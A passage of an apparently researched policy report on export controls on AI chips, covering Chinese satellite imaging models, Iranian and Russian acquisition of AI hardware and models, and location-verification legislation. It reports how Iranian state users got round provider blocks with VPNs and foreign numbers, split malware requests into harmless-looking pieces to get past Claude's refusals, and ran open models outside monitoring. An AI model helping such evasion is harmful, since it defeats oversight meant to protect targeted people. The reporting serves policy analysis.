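The A800 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips never reach full speed during training. Assuming that they managed 40 percent of it:

57,600 × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 2.6 × 10²² operations

The 40 percent is a guess, since the team did not publish a figure. The estimate would be 1.9 × 10²² at 30 percent and 3.2 × 10²² at 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took more than a thousand times as much computing.

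The 16 chips have a combined TPP of about 80,000 (16 × 4,992 = 79,872). The table compares this with the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, above which renting to Chinese companies is restricted.

| Training project | Chips | Combined TPP | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGEarthEye | 16 A800s | about 80,000 | 0.7% |
| SkySense | at least 640 A100s | at least 3.2 million | 27% |
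| Largest Llama 3.1 model | up to 16,000 H100s | about 253 million | 2,100% |

Yi and colleagues wrote that SkySense's developers had used more than 80 servers with eight A100s each. CGEarthEye nevertheless matched or beat SkySense on several tests and came close on most of the others. Both projects fall under the threshold, and a Chinese company could rent enough computing for 150 projects like CGEarthEye at once without reaching it.

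A limit low enough to cover 16 chips would also cover many university departments. Controls aimed at large clusters can slow the training of frontier language models while hardly affecting specialised military tools, which may need far less computing. The AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS dropped in 2025, would have left the same gap. It covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, nearly 4,000 times the number used to train CGEarthEye.

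The separate licence requirement for China applies to every A800, but it is difficult to enforce for so few chips because 16 are easy to miss in larger shipments. The 85 A100s that BIS agents found labelled as "contactor controllers" would have been enough for five such projects. At that consignment's stated value of $7,800 per chip, 16 would cost about $125,000, or 0.3 percent of the price of TEE-01B. A team that could get only eight chips could have trained the same models in 300 days.

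Running the finished models takes even less computing power. The team tested them on one RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with a TPP of about 2,300, well below the level at which gaming cards need a licence for export to China. The largest model processed 5,536 square kilometres an hour. A square as wide as TEE-01B's strip covers 219 square kilometres, so the card could search it in about two and a half minutes.

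### Where the evidence stops

CNBC based its report on Chinese corporate filings and news articles collected by Tesari, a private intelligence company that works for businesses and the US government. The documents are good evidence that Chang Guang has used Nvidia hardware and has military ambitions. In a stock exchange filing, Chang Guang described its target-detection technology as a critical part of "building a global database of key military targets", though the quoted passage does not name CGEarthEye. Mint adds that the data centre that processes Jilin-1's images belongs mostly to CapitalOnline, a Beijing cloud company that has more than 20,000 GPUs in total, 90 percent of them from Nvidia. It is unclear whether any are restricted models.

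It is not known how Chang Guang got its A800s. Civilian buyers in China could legally buy the chip until October 2023, and the dates are consistent with either a lawful or an unlawful purchase.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2022 | Nvidia begins producing the A800 |
| 23 October 2023 | The A800 needs a licence for China |
| 12 December 2023 | US Treasury sanctions Chang Guang |
| End of 2023 | Earliest date for a complete set of training images |
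| Late May 2024 | Earliest end of 150 days of training on the complete set |
| 6 June 2024 | Launch of TEE-01B |
| September 2024 | IRGC contract |
| 1 July 2025 | Yi and colleagues publish their paper |

The two training dates are inferences from the paper, which uses images from all four quarters of 2023. They suggest that Chang Guang trained the models after sales of the A800 had become illegal. But a company that bought the chips in early 2023 could lawfully keep using them, and Chang Guang could also have rented them or bought them second-hand inside China.

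A sale before October 2023 could also have been unlawful, because American rules already barred shipments to military users. Chang Guang presents itself as a commercial company, and the Treasury had not yet sanctioned it. Whether it counted as a military user depends on what it was doing at the time and what the seller knew.

The connection between the model and the satellite is weaker. Yi and colleagues describe software that analyses Jilin-1 images on computers on the ground. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* points out that CNBC did not show that TEE-01B used any AI, and selling a satellite does not mean supplying a model with it. Chang Guang also could not have finished training on the complete dataset more than about a week before the launch, so it can hardly have built the satellite around the resulting model.

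No published document shows that Iran has used CGEarthEye, but it could have done so in several ways. TEE-01B and the Jilin-1 satellites have the same manufacturer and similar resolution, so the model would probably work on the Iranian images after some adjustment. Chang Guang could have analysed the images as a service, or the "data infrastructure" in the IRGC's contract might have included image-analysis software. Yi and colleagues also promised to put their code and weights online, where an Iranian engineer could download them and run them on a gaming card.

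Some evidence suggests that Iran had its own analysts. On 24 August 2026 the United States sanctioned DadeNegar, an Iranian company that had allegedly helped the military choose targets and assess damage, partly with commercial Chinese satellite images. The US State Department's *United States Implements Operation Economic Outcast with Sanctions Targeting Iran's Military Activities* (2026) does not say whether DadeNegar used AI. The company may not have needed it, because software like CGEarthEye is most useful for searching huge areas, such as an ocean with a few warships in it. The Financial Times named about a dozen sites, which a few trained people could examine by eye every day.

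Stephen N R reports that CNBC acknowledged it could not tell whether the model had analysed the images connected with the strikes. He also notes there is no evidence that Nvidia knowingly supplied Iran.

Several headlines left out these qualifications. Mint's describes the AI as made "for" the Iranian-owned satellite, which nobody has shown. NDTV Profit describes Nvidia chips "used in a Chinese satellite system monitoring US military sites", as if they were part of the equipment that watched the bases. The Tom's Hardware article is sceptical, but its headline says Chang Guang trained the model and then sold Iran a satellite. Earth Eye was the seller, and the training could have taken place before or after the sale. The New Republic's headline went furthest by referring to Iran "using" Nvidia chips, though no source places any of these A800s in Iran or in Iranian hands.

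More's article, *Nvidia chips trained Chinese satellite AI linked to Iran's attacks*, is slightly more careful because its text links the attacks to the company's images, not to its model. An accurate headline would state that a Chinese company that built a satellite later used by Iran also trained an image model on 16 Nvidia chips.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia told CNBC that the A800 was four generations old, that it had not sold the chip since the 2023 controls took effect, and that its deliveries to China had complied with American rules. All three claims could be true if Chang Guang bought its chips through a reseller.

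Senator Jim Banks raised the report at the Senate hearing on 3 December and asked Jensen Huang how it made him feel. "Terrible, sir," Huang replied. Asked how it could happen, he said that he did not know, that old chips were available around the world, and that Nvidia would look into it.

Reuters found references to Nvidia's A100 chip in 35 patents, most of them from institutions that do research for the Chinese military. In response, Nvidia argued in October 2025 that reusing a few old, second-hand chips "doesn't enable anything new" and poses no threat to national security, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's autonomous military combat drone powered by DeepSeek highlights Nvidia reliance*.

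CGEarthEye supports only part of that argument. Nvidia is right that the chips were replaceable. SkySense already existed, 15 of the patents Reuters found mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips, and a project that needs only 16 A800s could probably have used a somewhat larger number of Chinese accelerators instead. But this doesn't mean a few old chips are harmless, because 16 were enough to train one of the best models of its kind at a company that advertises its database of military targets and that Washington accuses of helping two US enemies. A small number of chips may matter a good deal for finding aircraft on a runway, even though it matters little for building a rival to the leading language models.

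### Buying the product instead of the chip

Even if CGEarthEye never processed an Iranian image, TEE-01B shows how a sanctioned state can obtain an advanced capability without acquiring the hardware behind it. At the price in the case against Greg Lui, $36.6 million would have bought about 1,000 H100s in servers. The IRGC would have had to smuggle them in, power them and find spare parts, and would still have had no satellite images. Instead it bought a working service and left the difficult work to companies that could buy their equipment openly.

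AI can reach a buyer in the same way. If a Chinese company uses its own accelerators to find the aircraft in an image, it can send the customer a list of coordinates a few kilobytes long. American controls might make the company's chips slower or more expensive, but they restrict goods and technology, and such a list doesn't pass through customs. The supply of images is also large, since China has more than 640 commercial remote-sensing satellites, according to Chinese state media figures cited in a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima.

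The United States can still punish the seller, as it did in May 2026. Such punishment works best against companies that need dollars or Western customers, and the IRGC's contract was in yuan. UN sanctions would have been a stronger obstacle, but the old arms and missile restrictions on Iran were not in force in September 2024. They returned a year later, after the handover, and China does not recognise them.

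Commands to TEE-01B go through Emposat's ground stations, so Emposat or the Chinese government could cut off the IRGC's access at any time. Smuggled hardware does not have this drawback for Iran, because an H100 in Tehran keeps working without Nvidia's approval.

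## Foreign AI models and rented computing used from Iran

Someone in Tehran who gets access to ChatGPT can use it without obtaining AI chips, because the model runs on the company's chips in a data centre abroad. AI companies have repeatedly caught Iranian state bodies using their models. Other Iranian users download models with published weights and run them on whatever hardware they have.

### Training a model and using one

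Training sets a model's weights, and for a large model it uses hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less computing. The computer has to hold the weights in memory and do one round of multiplications for each word fragment it produces.

Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. It has about a trillion of them. Moonshot compressed most of them to half a byte each, so the download is about 594 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has slightly more memory than that:

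8 × 80 GB = 640 GB

The model fits, with 46 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. That is not much, but a server with eight 141-gigabyte H200s has 1,128 gigabytes and could serve many more people at once.

Training the model on the same eight H100s would be hopeless. Moonshot reported that it trained the underlying K2 model on 15.5 trillion word fragments, and that the model uses 32 billion of its weights for each one. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight used and fragment:

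6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the server would need about 30 years. Finishing in three months would take nearly 1,000 H100s.

Export controls can therefore stop a country from training such a model without stopping it from running one. The server would cost $282,000 at the price in the case against Greg Lui. Smaller models run on two gaming graphics cards, and using ChatGPT requires only an internet connection.

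### What Iranian users asked for

The best evidence comes from AI companies, because they can see what their users type. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which involved Iranians using its Claude models.

People working for three state propaganda institutions used Claude to draft campaign plans, manuals and posts in several languages, and made the posts look like the work of independent writers. Two linked domestic security units held 16 accounts. One unit used Claude mainly to write surveillance software. The other analysed 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition accounts. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

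Another user compiled public information about US Navy ships and personnel into targeting handbooks. Others profiled people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, or worked on malware, some of it aimed at Iranians. Anthropic found none of these users on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one malware developer, but did so less consistently when he split the job into harmless-looking pieces. It also refused the security units' explicit requests for profiling, but helped write many of their tools.

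The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that Iranian hackers were using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to write malware, find network weaknesses and create convincing false identities, according to Iran International's *Iran's military increasingly turns to ChatGPT and other AI tools* (2026). Cybersecurity Italia's *Iran*, an Italian summary of the same investigation, adds that Google found Iranian hackers using its chatbot far more heavily than more sophisticated groups from Russia, China or North Korea. OpenAI told the Financial Times that Iranian users typically wanted help with research, translation, debugging and short programs.

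### How much the models helped

Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (July 2026) concluded that AI had very likely sped up what Iran could already do and had not created new capabilities. It found the clearest effect in propaganda. The makers of a series of Lego-style videos mocking President Trump, whose customers include the Iranian government, said AI let them finish a two-minute film in about a day.

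AI companies had reached a similar conclusion about hacking. Google found "productivity gains" but no "novel capabilities" in early 2025, according to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described attackers adding AI to old methods to move faster. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, since neither wants to be known for teaching hackers new skills. But HarfangLab, a French security company, studied malware used against Iranian activists in January 2026 and similarly concluded that AI had helped the developer work quickly without making up for a "lack of deep technical understanding".

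The analysts who spoke to the Financial Times sounded more alarmed. Mint's *Iranian are weaponizing ChatGPT and Gemini for cyberattacks* quotes one of them as saying, "It has absolutely helped them raise their game." The two views are compatible. Iranian hackers often spend weeks chatting with a target under a false name before sending a malicious link, and an operator in Tehran may struggle to pass for a Californian recruiter for that long. Fluent English or Hebrew removes one of the main reasons such attacks fail, even though it is not a new hacking technique.

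Mint reports that the Emirates face more than half a billion cyberattacks a day, while Cybersecurity Italia gives half a million, which is far more plausible. Neither figure measures how many of the attacks involved AI.

Later reports suggest that Iranian hackers have begun to rely on AI for harder tasks. APT42, a hacking group linked to the IRGC, had moved from using AI to draft phishing messages to using it to develop parts of its attack infrastructure, according to Ynetnews' *Google*, an account of Google's September 2026 findings. On 2 December, Sabin's *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (2026) reported evidence that Iranian hackers were using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. The July assessment may therefore understate their current use of AI. Google had still not seen any hacking group run an autonomous attack from start to finish, according to Help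 Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

The evidence is weakest for the battlefield, where Recorded Future found no independent confirmation that Iran had used AI. The Financial Times reviewed about 300 articles from Iranian military journals and found studies of AI for drone guidance, electronic warfare and command decisions. The articles show what Iranian officers want to build, but they are not evidence that any of it works or that the armed forces run it on ChatGPT.

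### How providers block Iran

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in Iran. They can recognise Iranian users by IP address, phone country code or means of payment. Jafarbeklou's *The Right to Science Under Siege* describes how these checks appeared on home connections in Tehran in December 2025. Gemini reported that the country was not supported. OpenAI's site loaded, but Iran was missing from the list of countries whose phone numbers could be used to register.

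The propaganda workers whom Anthropic caught had got past such checks with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location. They revealed who they were by naming their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude. Jafarbeklou writes that an Iranian researcher cannot open an account even with a VPN. That may be true of a student with only an Iranian phone number, but an organisation under the culture ministry evidently could.

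Once a user has access, the company has to notice the misuse and close the account, and a determined user can open another. OpenAI first acted against STORM-2035, a likely Iranian influence operation, in August 2024. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reported more accounts linked to the operation in February, and OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) described another return in June. The bans did not end the operation, but they probably kept it small, since the February accounts had produced only a few tweets and articles.

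### Models that run without a provider

A company cannot monitor or shut down a copy of its model that runs on someone else's computer. *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See*, published in November 2026 by the Washington Institute, a think tank, argues that Iran's misuse of Claude gives a glimpse of what it may be doing unseen with open-weight models. This is an inference, and although Iran's national AI platform did run downloaded models, its known users were mostly civilian.

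Better-documented cases come from other countries. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a mass-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs a model on the agency's own computers, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped his design work but not the system. In northern Yemen, a group developing guided rockets with Claude's help had already built simulation software that worked offline.

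An Iranian security unit could work the same way, using an American model to write its software and a downloaded one to run it. How many people it could serve, and how quickly, would depend on how many chips it had. Iranian state bodies got Claude accounts even though they were forbidden to, which suggests that they found the American models better, or at least more convenient, than anything they could run themselves.

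### Renting GPUs abroad

An Iranian customer could also rent GPUs by the hour in a foreign data centre and run or train a model there. Eight H100s would cost about $14,000 a month at $2.50 per chip per hour, a common price in 2025. A government office or a medium-sized company could manage that far more easily than smuggling in a server.

The evidence that Iranians rent foreign GPUs is circumstantial. The Iranian cases described above involve finished models running on other people's chips, not rented GPUs. Iranian hackers would have a motive to rent, since Google considers the cost of computing and of access to the best models one of the main obstacles for hackers who want to use AI, according to Help Net Security. A small group of drone developers in Russia, which is also under heavy sanctions, rented a GPU machine for training while disguising its location from Anthropic. Iranian developers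 could presumably do the same, but this is a guess based on the Russian case.

The US embargo bars American cloud companies from serving customers in Iran, and Google Cloud refuses connections from Iranian addresses. Iranian banks are cut off from the main international payment network, so a customer there would need somebody abroad to pay. The November 2026 rule on remote access targets much larger rentals, but a foreign company that took an Iranian customer would now risk US secondary sanctions.

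Hackers can also steal computing. Ynetnews reports that a Chinese espionage group installed open models in the cloud accounts of organisations it had broken into, which gave it free computing and let it avoid the AI companies' monitoring.

### What the law allows and companies refuse

The same barriers also keep out people with no connection to the state, and the law does not require all of these barriers. OFAC issued General License D-2 in September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, so that Iranians could communicate more freely. It lets American companies provide services such as video calls, online learning and automatic translation, along with the cloud computing that supports them.

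Jafarbeklou, a researcher in international law who lives in Iran, argues that companies refuse far more than they have to, a practice known as over-compliance. To serve Iranian students, a company would have to tell them apart from sanctioned organisations. That costs money, Iran brings in almost no revenue, and a mistake could lead to a heavy fine, so it is cheaper to block the whole country.

Her tests found blocks on Google's research assistant NotebookLM and on Docker, which programmers use to package software so that it runs the same way on any computer. Without such tools, she points out, Iranian scientists cannot easily repeat a foreign colleague's work with the same code. Some use unverified services to get around the blocks, at the risk of exposing their data. One of the Iranian hackers Anthropic banned, for example, had built malicious pages that posed as tools for evading censorship.

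The economic argument is convincing, but not all of her examples are clearly over-compliance. OFAC issued the licence two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it does not mention chatbots. A lawyer could argue that it covers a model used for translation or teaching, but a model that writes software is harder to describe as a communication tool. Autodesk's engineering programs, another of her examples, probably fall outside the licence, in which case the company is only obeying the embargo.

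Jafarbeklou wants OFAC to send technology companies "comfort letters" promising not to punish them for giving Iranians free scientific and programming tools. A company can also apply for its own licence. The code-sharing site GitHub obtained one in 2021 and restored full service to Iranian developers, though Jafarbeklou still lists it among the sites that students have trouble using.

Letters would probably do more for programming tools than for chatbots. Anthropic also keeps Claude out of China, where no comparable embargo requires it, so fear of OFAC cannot be its only reason for blocking Iran. After finding Iranian security units among its users, it has little incentive to open the service to the whole country. The country block did not keep those units out, though, and it more easily stops students who have no foreign phone number.

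### Iran's own shutdown

In 2026 the Iranian government did more than any foreign company to cut off its researchers. It imposed an internet blackout on 8 January, during protests, and another when the war began on 28 February. The second was still in force in late May, when RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, called it the longest national shutdown since Libya's in 2011. Officials said the shutdown prevented cyberattacks and protected leaders from assassination. Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of the council that sets Iran's internet policy, disputed both claims and said some of the worst cyberattacks had come during shutdowns.

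An official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost at up to $40 million a day in April. $40 million is roughly the entire 2025 budget of Hossein Afshin's office, which bought the government's GPUs.

During the blackout, people with government connections could get unrestricted "white internet", and wealthier customers could buy "Internet Pro". A student with neither lost access to foreign models, whether or not the companies blocked Iran. The state's hackers evidently stayed online or worked from abroad, because the AI-assisted attacks described by the Financial Times continued during the spring ceasefire, while most of the country was still cut off.

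## Russia: AI servers through India and Nvidia modules in drones

Russia is also under heavy US sanctions, but it has a larger economy than Iran and more countries willing to trade with it. According to trade records, it bought many times more AI hardware in five months of 2024 than Iran is known to own. Its forces also use small Nvidia computers in drones, including one drone that Ukrainian intelligence believes Iran built.

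### 1,111 servers from a drug company

On 28 October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers, the PowerEdge XE9680, to Russia between April and August. The investigation, which The Edge Malaysia reprinted, relied on data from two trade-tracking firms. Dell sells this model with Nvidia or AMD chips. The data include the chip type for 998 of the servers, all of which had Nvidia H100s.

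With eight chips per server, that makes nearly 8,000 H100s. If a single owner linked them well, the chips could train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in about four and a half months. The reported speed of Iran's national platform is equivalent to that of at most 150 H100s.

The shipments were worth about $300 million, an average of $260,000 per server or $32,500 per chip. These prices are slightly lower than those in the case against Greg Lui. The declared value therefore shows no sign of the tripled prices that Iranian buyers reportedly pay, though Russian middlemen may have added fees that customs records would not include.

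The servers came from Malaysia. Dell's Indian subsidiary ordered them through Dell's Singapore branch. India imported 1,407 servers of the same model from Malaysia between March and August 2024. To Dell this looked like an ordinary delivery to India, where BIS did not require a licence for H100s. The published records do not show how the servers got from Dell to Shreya.

Shreya sold the servers to two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S LLC. Main Chain had existed for little more than a year, and its director had previously run a tourism agency and a tour operator. Nobody has publicly established who used the servers.

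Shreya had closer ties to Russia than most Indian drug makers did. The company started in Moscow in 1995, and it owed most of its debt to Promsvyazbank, a state bank that finances Russia's defence industry. It began shipping computer hardware to Russia in September 2022. A year later the United States sanctioned two of its Russian customers, two months after Shreya had stopped dealing with them and moved its business to Main Chain.

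### Legal in India, sanctioned in Washington

The exports broke no Indian law, because India has not joined the American and European sanctions on Russia. The US foreign direct product rules also apply to Russia, so servers assembled in Malaysia still needed a US licence to be shipped to Russia. But the US government had little hope of prosecuting a company in Mumbai that had complied with local law.

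Two days after Bloomberg's report, the Treasury sanctioned Shreya and Main Chain, which it spelled "Mein Chein", for operating in Russia's technology sector. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders* (2024) confirms that Shreya had sent Russia advanced servers designed for AI, but values its technology shipments since 2023 at only "tens of millions of dollars". Even $99 million would buy only about 380 servers at the average price. The Treasury may have counted only the shipments it could document, but it did not explain the figure.

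Despite the listing, OFAC (2024) told Americans that they could still trade with Shreya in medicines, its original business. Deccan Herald reported that, according to a US official, the action was meant to show India that Washington would punish Indian companies if talks failed. An Indian official had told Bloomberg that India's exports complied with Indian law. Shreya was still on the sanctions list at the end of 2025, and there appears to be no public report of a prosecution.

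Journalists would now find it harder to repeat Bloomberg's work. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that Russian customs data for 2025 lack 180 categories of high-tech goods that earlier data included, and concluded that Russia was hiding these imports to protect its suppliers from sanctions.

### Nvidia computers in weapons

The Jetson is a palm-sized Nvidia computer with a small GPU, made for robots and smart cameras. The Institute for Science and International Security identified one in Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone. Ukrainian investigators have since found a newer version, the Jetson Orin, in Russian V2U and Molniya drones, in a Shahed-136 and in a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom.

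Ukrainian forces shot down the Shahed over Sumy region in June 2025. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch. This one, from a series marked MS, also had an infrared camera. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reports that the Jetson compares the camera's pictures with preloaded models so that the drone can correct its aim or choose a target automatically. The drone also had a radio modem for sending video or receiving commands from an operator.

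Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a Ukrainian general who called the drone a "digital predator" that decides and strikes without outside commands. A later attack suggests more limited autonomy. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had sent the drone to that station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, took over only for the last stretch. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

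The investigators found Jetsons in the wreckage of other drones. One module held unencrypted files containing pictures of the terrain and code that listed the kinds of objects to attack. Several of the drones had no antenna for remote control, which also suggests they flew the final approach on their own.

### Who built the Shahed and who bought the module

Ukraine's military intelligence judged that Iran had made the Shahed, based on its body material, design and electronic layout, according to Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI*. The drone also had an Iranian satellite navigation system, Nasir, which resists jamming. The agency thought some of the changes might be joint Russian and Iranian work. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* describes the same drone as an upgraded Geran-2, the version Russia builds itself. Iranian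 manufacture would fit a claim relayed by Gwara Media that Iran had just resumed sending Russia assembled drones, for the first time since 2023.

Russia could have added the camera and the Jetson even if Iran built the airframe. The find is therefore good evidence that a weapon of Iranian design carried an Nvidia computer, but weaker evidence that Iran's own drone factories install Nvidia computers.

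No public account traces any of these modules to a particular seller. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin. It said it does not sell the product in Russia, but resellers offer it widely and it cannot track every device. The module in the missile dates from March 2025, so it reached Russia three years after the United States restricted such exports. Ukrainian authorities say about 60 percent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons come through China, but that figure covers all foreign components, not just these modules.

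### Below the chip thresholds, inside the embargo

War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), an entry in Ukrainian military intelligence's database of weapon parts, identifies the Shahed's module as a Jetson Orin Nano developer kit. Nvidia rates the kit at up to 67 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or about 33 trillion without it, which is how BIS counts. Multiplying 33 by the 8-bit length gives a TPP of roughly 270.

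| Control | Limit | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Main TPP threshold for AI chips | 4,800 | about 270 |
| Lowest TPP under the strictest density control | 1,600 | about 270 |
| Iran list: operations per second | 8 trillion | about 33 trillion |
| Iran list: processor clock rate | 25 megahertz | up to 1,700 megahertz |

The Jetson module has about a sixtieth of an H100's TPP, but that is plenty for a drone because the module only has to run a trained recognition model. A compact model needs perhaps 30 billion operations per picture. At 30 pictures a second, that is 0.9 trillion operations per second, less than 3 percent of the module's rated speed.

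BIS could lower the main threshold enough to cover a Jetson, but the rule would also cover huge numbers of ordinary robots, cameras and computers. The embargo on Iran avoids this problem because it applies to chips of any speed. For Russia, the United States and its allies list types of product found in Russian weapons. The list has 50 customs codes in four tiers, ranging from integrated circuits to machine tools, according to RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia’s War Machine*.

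A shop in Shenzhen can therefore lawfully buy a Jetson, but nobody may send it on to Moscow or Tehran without a licence. That licence requirement is very hard to enforce when the product costs a few hundred dollars and fits in a pocket. The wider record is also discouraging. According to Gerut, Ukraine's corruption prevention agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 percent of them American.

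### Russia's AI plans and its shortage of chips

Russia has not become a leading AI power despite obtaining thousands of H100s. In November 2025 President Putin called for a national task force to oversee development of Russian generative models and said the country could not depend on foreign ones. Security and intelligence agencies were to use only Russian models. Putin wanted AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles, about $137 billion, to Russia's GDP by 2030, according to Tportal's *Sami su si krivi*.

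A Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other AI chips in 2024 were 84 percent below their pre-war level. China and Hong Kong supplied 92 percent of these imports, up from 22 percent in 2021, according to *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, Hindustan Times' reprint of the Journal article. These figures are hard to reconcile with $300 million worth of servers from India. The analysis probably counted chips sold separately and missed complete servers, which have their own customs code. If so, Russia's supply fell by less than 84 percent.

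Russia was still short of chips in 2026. In September German Gref, the head of the state-owned Sberbank, which leads Russia's AI work, named the lack of modern GPUs as one of the main obstacles, according to Veja's *Drones ucranianos atingem maior centro de dados da Rússia*. LB.ua reports that Ukraine's foreign intelligence service said in November that smuggled deliveries of servers and GPUs had shrunk from thousands of units to single units. Russian companies were renting computing power abroad instead. Their spending on all foreign IT services rose by almost a third in the second quarter, to 75 billion roubles, or about $900 million.

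Ukraine has an interest in showing that sanctions work, and its claim that supplies have nearly stopped may be overstated. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, said in October that components were still arriving by indirect routes, but at higher prices and through middlemen willing to take the risk.

That month Ukrainian drones hit four data centres, three run by the technology company Yandex and one by Sberbank. One of the Yandex sites housed two of the company's three supercomputers, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*. The Sberbank site was due to house Russia's most powerful supercomputer from 2027. Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!* reports that the sites hit in October made up about 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity and that full repairs could take six months. In response, Putin approved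 a programme to build data centres in the distant coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, where old mines could shelter them, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom.

Sberbank estimates that Russian developers are up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who now works in London, says they are years behind. They may disagree partly because they are measuring different things, since some leading Russian models build on Chinese ones with published weights, so they are a poor guide to Russia's own computing power.

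### Russia and Iran compared

Shreya's servers cost more than seven times the 2025 budget of the Iranian office that bought the government's GPUs. But one agency of Iran's defence ministry imported $2.3 billion of goods in eighteen months, so Iran could probably have paid for a similar order if it had put AI ahead of missiles and drones. Russia has not spent enough to compete at the frontier either. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the Russian investor Stepan Gershuni told the New York Times that a serious rival to the leading models would cost several billion dollars or even tens of billions, which Russian businesses do not have.

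Russia has a clearer advantage in its choice of transit countries. Iran's buyers have relied heavily on the Emirates, while Russia has also used China, Hong Kong and Turkey. Fortune (2024) reported that India, Malaysia and Thailand became new routes as Western governments put pressure on some of the existing ones. By then India was the second-largest supplier of restricted technology to Russia, after China. India pays for Russian oil partly in rupees, which Russia has to spend somewhere, and the EU's chief sanctions official blamed this stock of rupees for the growth in shipments. Iran had no comparable stock in 2024 because India had stopped buying its oil in 2019.

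However, Iranian buyers have some access to the Indian market. The United States has sanctioned more than 30 Indian people and companies under its Iran programmes, according to Jenner & Block's *OFAC Casts Wide Net with Sanctions Against Russia-Linked Indian Targets*. A trader in Mumbai could in principle sell Iran the same Dell servers, but no public record shows such a sale.

Chinese accelerators have reached Russia, at least for trials. In April 2026 the state bank VTB was testing a cluster of Chinese GPUs as a replacement for Nvidia's, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv. Its deputy chief executive, Vadim Kulik, admitted that importing such technology on an industrial scale was difficult. Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat model. Huawei's Ascend 950 is the most likely choice, according to Telepolis' *Rosja uśmiecha się do Chin. Wszystko z powodu sankcji Zachodu*, but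 Sberbank would have to compete for it with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. It would also have to adapt software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Iran would face the same competition for chips but as a smaller customer, and there is no documented case of it obtaining even a trial cluster.

Neither Russia nor Iran can soon end its shortage by making its own chips. Russian companies designed processors before the war, but TSMC, which manufactured some of the best of them, stopped deliveries in 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported that Russian factories aim to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030, while Telepolis gives the goal as 65 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer technology, and Nvidia was already selling 65-nanometre GPUs in 2008 and 28-nanometre ones in 2012. In January 2026 Sberbank paid 27 billion roubles, roughly $350 million, for 41.9 percent of Element, Russia's largest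 electronics maker, which mainly produces industrial and military parts. Iran's Sahand project has produced no known AI chip.

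## Checking where chips are: the Chip Security Act and location verification

A company that has sold an AI chip usually cannot tell where it is a year later, and neither can the US government. Dell apparently believed that its servers were going to India, and according to prosecutors, Supermicro's auditors counted more than two thousand replicas as real machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume officials can check who is using a chip and detect diversion after the sale, but give them no way to do so. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to provide a way. In early December 2026 it was close to becoming law.

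### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the original Senate bill. It gave exporters 180 days to add location verification to their chips and required them to report diversion or tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Eight House members introduced a companion bill on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

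Later versions are slower and more flexible. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered the bill as an amendment to the House defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department 210 days to report to Congress on possible methods and a year to issue a final rule. After that, a company could not export an advanced data-centre chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country without a "chip security mechanism", some reliable way to check whether anyone has illegally diverted it.

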